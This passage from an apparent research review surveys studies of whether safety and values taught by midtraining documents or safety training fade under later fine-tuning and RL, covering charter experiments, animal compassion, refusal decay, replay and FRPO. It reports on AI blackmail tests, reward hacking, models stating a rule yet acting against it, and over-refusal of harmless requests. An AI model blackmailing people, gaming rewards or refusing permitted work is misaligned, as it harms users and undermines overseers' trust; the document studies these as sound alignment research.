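Anthropic and OpenAI both found that training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail. OpenAI tested for it with a lightly adapted version of the scenario in which Anthropic first described the problem. Their findings differ on how far the benefit spreads. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good conduct and described a whole character, whereas OpenAI's showed AIs choosing the better of two actions. OpenAI suggests trying richer material, such as documents that teach the model its rules and give examples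 of reasoning about them.

### When a little later data points the other way

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested how much contrary data it takes to override what a model has learned from documents. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A crew can be the right choice because it is the cheapest or because a written charter gives it precedence, for instance for having made the fewest voyages that year. For some models, the midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow the charter; for others, they described dispatchers who maximize profit.

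After midtraining and general instruction tuning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,192 ambiguous examples of the task, in which the charter's crew was always the cheapest. They then tested the models on cases where it was not. The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters and 190 million tokens of midtraining, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time if its midtraining documents had described the charter. If they had described profit, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

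Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant picked the crew that the model's documents argued against. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the model trained on the charter, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. The documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens as those 164 examples. Smaller models and models with different amounts of midtraining showed the same sensitivity.

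This is less surprising than the token counts make it seem. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so training on them favors neither. Only the other 164 distinguished between the motives, and they all favored the same one. Real post-training may be similar. An algebra problem has the same answer for an honest model as for a dishonest one, so a few tasks that reward cheating could have an influence far out of proportion to their share of the mixture. The loss is not decay, since the 164 examples demonstrate the unwanted choice, but it shows that a small opposing signal can be enough to undo earlier training.

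Ordinary questions did not reveal the change. The model that now usually chose the cheapest crew still answered questions about the charter correctly, and it stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar split between stated beliefs and conduct. The study used documents to teach a model that exploiting flaws in a reward is compatible with being well aligned. This was meant to keep the model from misbehaving more widely once it learned to exploit such flaws. The model endorsed the belief even under adversarial questioning, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior. Putting the same idea in the prompts during training largely prevented it.

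RL also weakened the influence of the documents, even though every example was ambiguous. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT, but by only 8 points after GRPO without written reasoning. Both the midtrained model and the control came to prefer the cheapest crew. Comparing prices is probably easier than applying several clauses in order, so a model may earn the reward more reliably by comparing prices, which RL then reinforces. When the models reasoned before answering, the midtrained one sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

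A second invented setting comes closer to a test of decay. The documents described a fictional version of Python with eight unusual rules, such as a double semicolon at the end of every line. The fine-tuning examples used only four of these rules. Models followed the other four less as fine-tuning went on, at every model size tested. This looks like decay, although the examples may also have suggested that the omitted rules didn't matter.

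Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and the researchers expect leading laboratories have better methods than theirs. The invented settings are useful because pretraining taught the models nothing about them. But for the same reason, the rest of a model's knowledge doesn't support the values in them, whereas it would support a value such as honesty.

### Compassion for animals after helpfulness and coding data

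Compassion for animals is a useful value for testing decay because ordinary post-training data rarely mentions it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes. They trained a second copy on questions and compassionate answers. Their test, ANIMA, describes situations in farming, research or wildlife management, and a judge scores whether the model's advice takes the animals into account.

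| Unrelated instruction examples seen afterward | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Almost all of the documents' advantage disappeared within 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison is not quite fair, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did. The second copy also became more compassionate while training on data unrelated to animals, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect is due to differences in the structure of the data. The scores therefore partly reflect how well a model answers such questions, not only what it values.

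The effects of training on documents lasted in *Alignment Pretraining* but not in the researchers' own work. They suggest this is because the earlier study added its documents before any instruction tuning, while they added theirs after it. Order can't be the whole explanation, because SFT also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which they describe as starting from a pretrained model. The amount of text may also matter, since the earlier study used about 500 million tokens of documents even in its shortest version, compared with about 5 million in theirs.

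Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared helpfulness data with coding data in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They used a similar model trained on 3,000 rows of compassion data and applied either SFT with 5,000 examples or GRPO with 1,500 prompts. They tested the models on the same 30 English questions from a newer version of ANIMA.

| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness data | 35.7% |
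| SFT on coding data | 65.2% |
| GRPO on helpfulness data | 15.4% |
| GRPO on coding data | 30.3% |

Compassion fell by about two-fifths after SFT on helpfulness data but did not change significantly after SFT on coding data. When asked how to deal with several hundred wild horses on a cattle property, the helpfulness model recommended culling and fencing and estimated the cost per head. The coding model also listed culling as possibly the most effective option, but it raised the ethical difficulties and described fertility control and relocation. The gap between the two models was almost as large in other languages, although all the SFT data was in English.

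The helpfulness model may also have lost general ability. On control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't suffer, it scored 22%, compared with 56% before SFT and 78% for the coding model. The study included no third kind of data, such as mathematics, so it can't show whether helpfulness data is unusually damaging or coding data does unusually little damage.

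GRPO surprisingly reduced compassion more than SFT did, with less than a third as many training examples, whereas Chen and colleagues found that RL caused much less forgetting than SFT. The reward is one likely reason. Both GRPO runs used reward models trained on human preferences, even the coding run, which did not check programs by running them. Such a model may give lower scores to advice that brings up animals when the user didn't ask about them, which would reduce compassion. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that RL with a helpfulness reward model from the same source did not reduce compassion. Small runs by one group thus gave conflicting results on the effect of RL, and the two GRPO runs in the later study also used different reward models, so the SFT comparison is the more reliable part of this work.

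### Equal refusal rates, unequal losses under arithmetic RL

Arithmetic is a more neutral task than any of these. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, taught models to refuse and then rewarded them only for correct arithmetic. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, taken 49 billion tokens into its pretraining, and trained each copy on a final 500 million tokens of a single type of text. One type was general web text, and another was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals.

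After SFT, the copy with web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer either. The researchers then used GRPO with a KL penalty to train both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy. The researchers repeated the comparison on the number puzzle Countdown, and with DPO on general helpfulness preferences. The table gives the average fall in refusals over three seeds.

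| Later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| RL on Countdown | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |
| DPO on helpfulness | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

These RL results are the clearest evidence of fading in the studies discussed so far. The reward for a correct divisor does not favor answering harmful requests, yet refusals fell substantially. The share of harmful requests that the copy with web text did not refuse rose from about 10% to about 27%. Again, refusal rates measured before the run did not predict the difference.

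The protection depended on both the content and the position of the final window. A window of text about AI governance, model rules and human values contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, but it gave no consistent protection. A copy trained on filtered web text and then on safety text lost an average of about 21 points under DPO, while a copy trained on the same material in the opposite order lost about 36. Training on another 500 million tokens of ordinary web text removed most of the benefit.

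Several features of the study limit how far it applies to production models. The model was very immature, scoring about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing on a test with four options per question. The effect of the safety window also shrank when the researchers started from later checkpoints. Under DPO, it preserved 9.1 points of refusals at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and only about 0.5 at 4 trillion. At that last checkpoint, the copy with web text still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with about 57% at the early one. A fully pretrained model seems to keep its refusals much better, whichever text comes last. The researchers did not repeat the arithmetic RL at the later checkpoints.

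Lu and colleagues measured refusals by searching the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". This would count a nonsensical reply after arithmetic RL as a lost refusal. A trained classifier agreed with the phrase search on the models before and after DPO, but the researchers did not report this check for the models trained with RL. They also found at most a weak difference between the two copies in how harmful their answers were. The copy with safety text refused more harmless requests too, so part of what it kept was a general tendency to refuse.

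### Sources of the disagreement

The table sets out the main differences between the studies. No single study varies all of these factors.

| Study | Model | Early text | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion parameters | About 5.5 billion tokens | SFT and DPO, with safety data | Most of the advantage remained |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 340 million tokens | SFT and RLVR, no safety data | Advantage remained only near the documents |
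| Kutasov and colleagues | Small Claude model | Documents on the constitution | SFT, then RL on harmlessness | Advantage remained |
| Baines and colleagues | 110 billion parameters | 190 million tokens | SFT, 2% of it conflicting | Motive largely reversed |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion parameters | About 5 million tokens | SFT on unrelated instructions | Advantage disappeared |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 500 million tokens | SFT, then RL on arithmetic | Refusals fell, but less with safety text |

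Much of the apparent conflict between *Alignment Pretraining* and OpenAI comes from how closely their tests resembled the documents. Both found that good documents helped on the same multiple-choice questions, but in OpenAI's models the effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. *Alignment Pretraining* never used tests that different. Even its textbook questions had the same two-option format, and a language model wrote them the same way as the rest. OpenAI's models also scored much higher on the shared questions to begin with, which left less room for the documents to help.

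The later training data explains more of the remaining differences than the documents do. Values lasted when later training supported them, as in Anthropic's RL, and largely disappeared when even a small part of it opposed them. Neutral training had mixed effects. Coding SFT left compassion intact and OpenAI's RL coincided with better conduct, but arithmetic RL weakened refusals in a very small model, and unrelated instruction data erased the gain from documents about animals.

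Model size has a less consistent effect. In the charter experiments, documents on clauses that the later examples never required raised the largest model's adherence to those clauses from 19% to 53%, compared with 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter model. A 4-billion-parameter model did not respond to midtraining. But the larger models were no more resistant to conflicting examples, so size seems to help a model learn from documents more than it helps it retain what it learned.

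The final-window study suggests that the amount of early text should be judged relative to all of pretraining. Safety text clearly protected refusals when it amounted to about 1% of the tokens that came before it, and hardly protected them at about 0.01%. For Beam, 1% would be 238 billion tokens, about 700 times as much as OpenAI used in its midtraining. The charter experiments show that smaller amounts can still teach a model something, but teaching a value and making it resistant to later training may require very different amounts of text.

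## Keeping safety in place during later training

Developers can protect safe behavior by adding something to later training, such as safety examples, or by changing the original safety training so that its effects last longer. These methods provide evidence about decay only if researchers also measure what happens without them.

### Replay in sequential fine-tuning

Replay mixes some earlier training data into later training. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a chat model on news summaries might add a few hundred harmful requests paired with refusals. In an early study of such mixtures, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that a small number of safety examples made instruction-tuned models considerably safer, while too many made them refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They started from pretrained models, so the study doesn't measure how much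 safety data a model needs to keep safe behavior it has already learned.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, started from chat models instead. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. In the replay versions, they added the same 500 safety examples to every task, making up 9% of each task's training data. These were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that resemble attacks, with helpful answers. They kept only prompts that the original model already handled correctly.

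The study separates two ways of using these examples. A model can train on the supplied answers, as in ordinary SFT. Alternatively, it can train by distillation to match the scores that the original model gave each possible next token, whether or not the original model behaved well. The training program minimizes

task loss + β · (loss on the supplied answers) + α · (squared difference from the original model's scores).

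Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four versions. The table shows the share of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, that the model answered harmfully, and the share of 500 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench that it refused. Results for the trained versions are averages over three task orders.

| Version | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless prompts refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless prompts refused |
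|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The decay is clearer in Llama because it started out much safer. Without replay, its rate of harmful answers rose more than sixfold. It also stopped refusing most of the harmless prompts, so the training weakened its tendency to refuse requests in general, not only harmful ones. After task-only training in each of the six possible orders, both models gave more harmful answers than they had at the start.

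The order of the tasks mattered. The science questions raised Llama's rate by 5 points when they came first, but by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where they came last. Earlier fine-tuning may therefore make a model easier to damage later. A developer who tests each new dataset only on the original model would miss this.

A compute-matched baseline kept the 500 safety examples in the batches but gave them no effect on training. Its average rates of harmful answers were within 3.3 points of those in the ordinary task-only runs, so the additional updates don't explain the replay versions' safety.

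### Keeping old refusals or teaching new ones

Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior. Llama still refused harmful requests but also still refused most of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, and Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Supplied answers made both models far safer than they had been originally, but they also refused harmless prompts much more often. Llama's refusal rate on the harmless XSTest prompts, for instance, rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

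The models' activations suggest that training on supplied answers taught new refusal behavior. The researchers computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after training with distillation, but only 6% after training with supplied answers. The model trained on supplied answers therefore seems to refuse largely by some other means, although the researchers tested only one layer, and a different layer or direction might explain its refusals. The difference was much smaller in Mistral (32% against 19%).

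Researchers who see a low rate of harmful answers after replay therefore can't assume that the original safety training survived. Distillation is a better test of whether a small amount of upkeep can preserve existing behavior, and in this study a small amount was enough.

The safety examples affected training more than their 9% share suggests. The program averages the task loss and the safety loss separately within each small batch, then adds them. With β at 1, a single safety example in a batch counts as much as all the task examples together, which may help explain the over-refusal. In two task orders, using an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts lowered Mistral's refusals of harmless prompts by 11 to 15 points but raised its harmful answers by 1 to 6 points. The researchers did not vary the total number of safety examples, so the study doesn't show how few would be enough.

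Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT lost much less safety in a smaller test. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% without replay, and stayed at 2.1% with both forms of replay. An earlier Gemma model also lost little safety during fine-tuning on harmless data, so some models may need much less upkeep than others.

The researchers also tried SafeLoRA, which needs no safety examples. It compares a chat model's parameters with those of its pretrained version to estimate what safety training changed, and alters fine-tuning updates that point in other directions. Applied after training, it cut Llama's harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not help Mistral, although a stricter one did in one task order.

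### Training safety to withstand later changes

Replay depends on whoever does the later training, and an outsider training an open model may not use it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes changing the original safety training. Its method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), aims to produce a model whose reward stays high even after later training.

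Let π be the model during safety training, π₀ the model before it, and Q any model that later fine-tuning might produce. FRPO assumes that fine-tuning moves a model only a limited distance, so that KL(Q‖π) is at most ρ on average. It then maximizes the reward of the worst such model:

max over π of [ min over Q of (average reward under Q) − β · KL(π‖π₀) ].

Developers can't try every Q, but the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst Q reweights the model's answers as RL under a KL penalty does, but with the sign of the reward reversed: each answer y gets the weight exp(−r(y)/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ depends on ρ. In effect, FRPO prepares the model for later training that seeks out its worst answers. Substituting this Q into the objective and treating λ as a fixed setting leaves

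maximize −λ · ln E[exp(−r/λ)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over the model's own answers. When λ is very large, the first term becomes the ordinary average reward. When λ is moderately large, it is approximately the average reward minus the variance of the reward divided by 2λ, so FRPO favors models that score consistently.

In an invented example, one model always scores 0.8, and another scores 1 on nine answers in ten and 0 on the tenth, for an average of 0.9. Ordinary RL favors the second model. With λ = 0.2, the first term of the FRPO objective is 0.80 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, so FRPO favors the first. With λ = 2, the values are 0.80 and 0.87, so FRPO favors the second.

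The algorithm needs no more computation than GRPO:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the program computes each one's advantage, A, as its score minus the group's average.
2. It weights each answer by exp(−A/λ). With λ = 0.2, an answer that scores 0.2 below average gets a weight of 2.7, and one that scores 0.2 above average gets 0.37.
3. It corrects for the error that comes from estimating the formula with only eight answers.
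4. It updates the model to make heavily weighted answers less likely, subject to the KL penalty.

The program also adds a term that stabilizes training, without which the model collapsed into random text.

To choose λ, the team used the approximation λ ≈ s/√(2ρ), where s is the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.07 after safety training, and ρ is the limit on KL divergence. Most of their fine-tuning runs moved models by a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and models that moved further lost much of their general ability. Using this range for ρ gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35, and 0.2 worked best in trials. However, the theory limits the divergence of whole answers, which is many times larger than the divergence per token, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

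### FRPO against ordinary RL

The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both GRPO and FRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The two methods produced similar safety scores, with GRPO slightly ahead. The team then fine-tuned the models for one pass through Alpaca and averaged the results over three runs. As this training moved the models further from their starting points, the GRPO versions fell behind the FRPO versions in safety. With λ at 0.2, the FRPO versions refused more HarmBench requests and gave less harmful answers than the GRPO versions.

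The FRPO models also kept more of their safety, without learning less, when the team fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. The Mistral model trained with FRPO scored 56.2% on the mathematics test, compared with 55.5% for the GRPO version, and the two scored about the same on general knowledge and coding. The benefit was clearer in an experiment on preserving mathematical ability. After SFT on coding data, a mathematics model trained with GRPO fell from 73.0% to 42.3% on competition problems, while one trained with FRPO (λ = 2) fell only to 64.5%. Both gained about equally in coding.

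FRPO slowed the loss of safety but did not prevent it. After fine-tuning with GRPO and a general helpfulness reward, all the safety-trained models gave more harmful answers. Their answers also became longer, which made the harmful ones more detailed. Models trained with a smaller λ stayed safer but improved slightly less in helpfulness. These results are evidence that safety decays under RL as well as SFT, although a helpfulness reward may favor harmful compliance more than a neutral reward would.

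FRPO is also limited in theory because it can only discourage bad answers that the model writes during safety training, and later SFT can teach others. That may be why replay still helped. The FRPO models kept more of their safety when the mathematics data also included 5% of the safety prompts with new answers.

FRPO and GRPO models with nearly equal safety scores lost safety at different rates. This difference came from the method of safety training, whereas in the arithmetic RL experiments it came from the last text in pretraining. How quickly safe behavior fades therefore depends partly on how the model learned it, so a developer may be able to reduce the upkeep needed during later training.

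### What developers disclose

Reflection AI reports that during RL with the 5% safety weight, the alignment teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, and its helpful answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Merging this teacher with the agentic expert reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the drop in helpful answers.

The drop in refusals during merging could be decay, a correction of over-refusal, or an effect of the agentic expert's capability training. Reflection AI reports no comparable run with the safety weight set to zero, so its figures don't show what the 5% weight prevented.

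The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how the British company Locai Labs adapted NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super by training it in Welsh, British culture and the use of computer terminals. To prevent forgetting, the company mixed in the original model's answers to chat prompts, examples of its reasoning and some of its original instruction-following data. This replay data made up about 22% of the examples but about 10% of the tokens. None of the nine datasets is labeled as safety data.

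On AgentHarm, which contains 110 malicious tasks for tool-using models, Jupiter-N's harm score was 73.4%, compared with 78.6% for the original model. With written reasoning, the scores were 53.8% and 55.4%. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the original model had little safe behavior to lose on this test. The report also includes no version trained without replay, so we can't tell from it whether general replay protects safety.

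Locai Labs compared training with and without replay on a model with 4 billion parameters, but measured only instruction following and mathematics. Instruction following fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without replay, but only to 88.2% with replay of chat and instruction data. Mathematics fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. The company changed other settings between runs, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that replay mainly protects the abilities it covers. If so, replaying ordinary conversations may do little to preserve refusals.

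### Do solved safety tasks stay solved?

Reflection AI's rule of dropping safety tasks that the model handles reliably after SFT has no immediate downside, since such prompts rarely affect GRPO. But the rule works only if solved tasks stay solved without further training or the remaining, harder tasks keep them solved. The second condition is plausible, since a model that learns to resist a disguised request will probably still refuse the plain one. It is less plausible for a kind of harm that no longer appears in the training mixture.

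Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show that the first assumption can fail. Llama gave safe answers to 94% of the HarmBench requests at first, but after the three tasks it gave harmful answers to 38%. At least a third of the requests it had handled safely therefore now got harmful answers. Training on replay examples prevented this loss, even though the original model handled all of those prompts correctly, and Reflection AI removes prompts of that kind. These experiments used SFT, which generally damages refusals more than RL does, although a very small model also had a substantial loss in the arithmetic RL experiments.

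Keeping a small sample of solved tasks would protect against this. If a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a harmful answer, and the task almost never affects training. If refusals fall to 90%, about 81% of groups contain one, and GRPO begins to correct the model. The share of solved tasks that start to produce failures would also directly measure decay during the run. The drawback is the computation needed to write and grade answers that usually don't change the model.

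### The costs of upkeep

| Method | Over-refusal | Other abilities | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with supplied answers | Mistral: from 13% to 66% on OR-Bench | Task scores about the same | About 10% more updates per task |
| Replay with distillation | Mistral: from 13% to 18% on OR-Bench | Task scores about the same | The same, plus the original model's scores for 500 examples |
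| FRPO | No sign of an increase during safety training | About the same after mathematics SFT | None beyond GRPO |
| 5% safety weight for Beam's alignment teacher | Helpful answers to harmless requests fell 10.5% during RL, then mostly recovered | Not reported separately | 5% of the mixture, plus a judge |

Over-refusal is the largest of these drawbacks, and tests of ordinary ability don't detect it. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, different versions of each model scored about the same on code, summaries and science questions, although some refused far more harmless requests than others. OpenAI found the same pattern with 5% trait data.

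The same amount of safety training can also have smaller side effects in a larger model. In early versions of Beam, Reflection AI increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or recipe. Over-refusal fell by almost half, while the share of harmful requests handled correctly fell by about 3%. Results from small open models may therefore overstate the side effects of continued safety training at a leading laboratory.

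### What a successful small dose proves

A model that stays safe with a small amount of safety data might have stayed safe without it. OpenAI reports only final scores for its trait experiment, so we can't tell whether this was the case there. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also report the starting models' scores, so we can work out how much of the benefit of supplied answers came from preventing a drop in score and how much from new learning.

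| Model | Total benefit | Loss prevented | New safety taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 69.6 − 1.0 = 68.6 points | 69.6 − 52.1 = 17.5 points | 52.1 − 1.0 = 51.1 points |
| Llama | 38.3 − 1.2 = 37.1 points | 38.3 − 5.8 = 32.5 points | 5.8 − 1.2 = 4.6 points |

About three-quarters of replay's benefit for Mistral came from new learning, while nearly all of its benefit for Llama came from preventing loss. Comparing only the final models would make replay seem to protect Mistral better against decay, even though Llama had lost more.

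Even if removing safety data is shown to weaken safe behavior, that doesn't show whether the behavior faded or other rewards pushed it out, because enough safety data would hold it steady in both cases. The smallest amount of safety data that works would be more informative. If safe behavior only fades, that amount should depend mainly on how much the other training changes the model, but if other rewards push it out, the amount should rise with the strength of the opposing reward.
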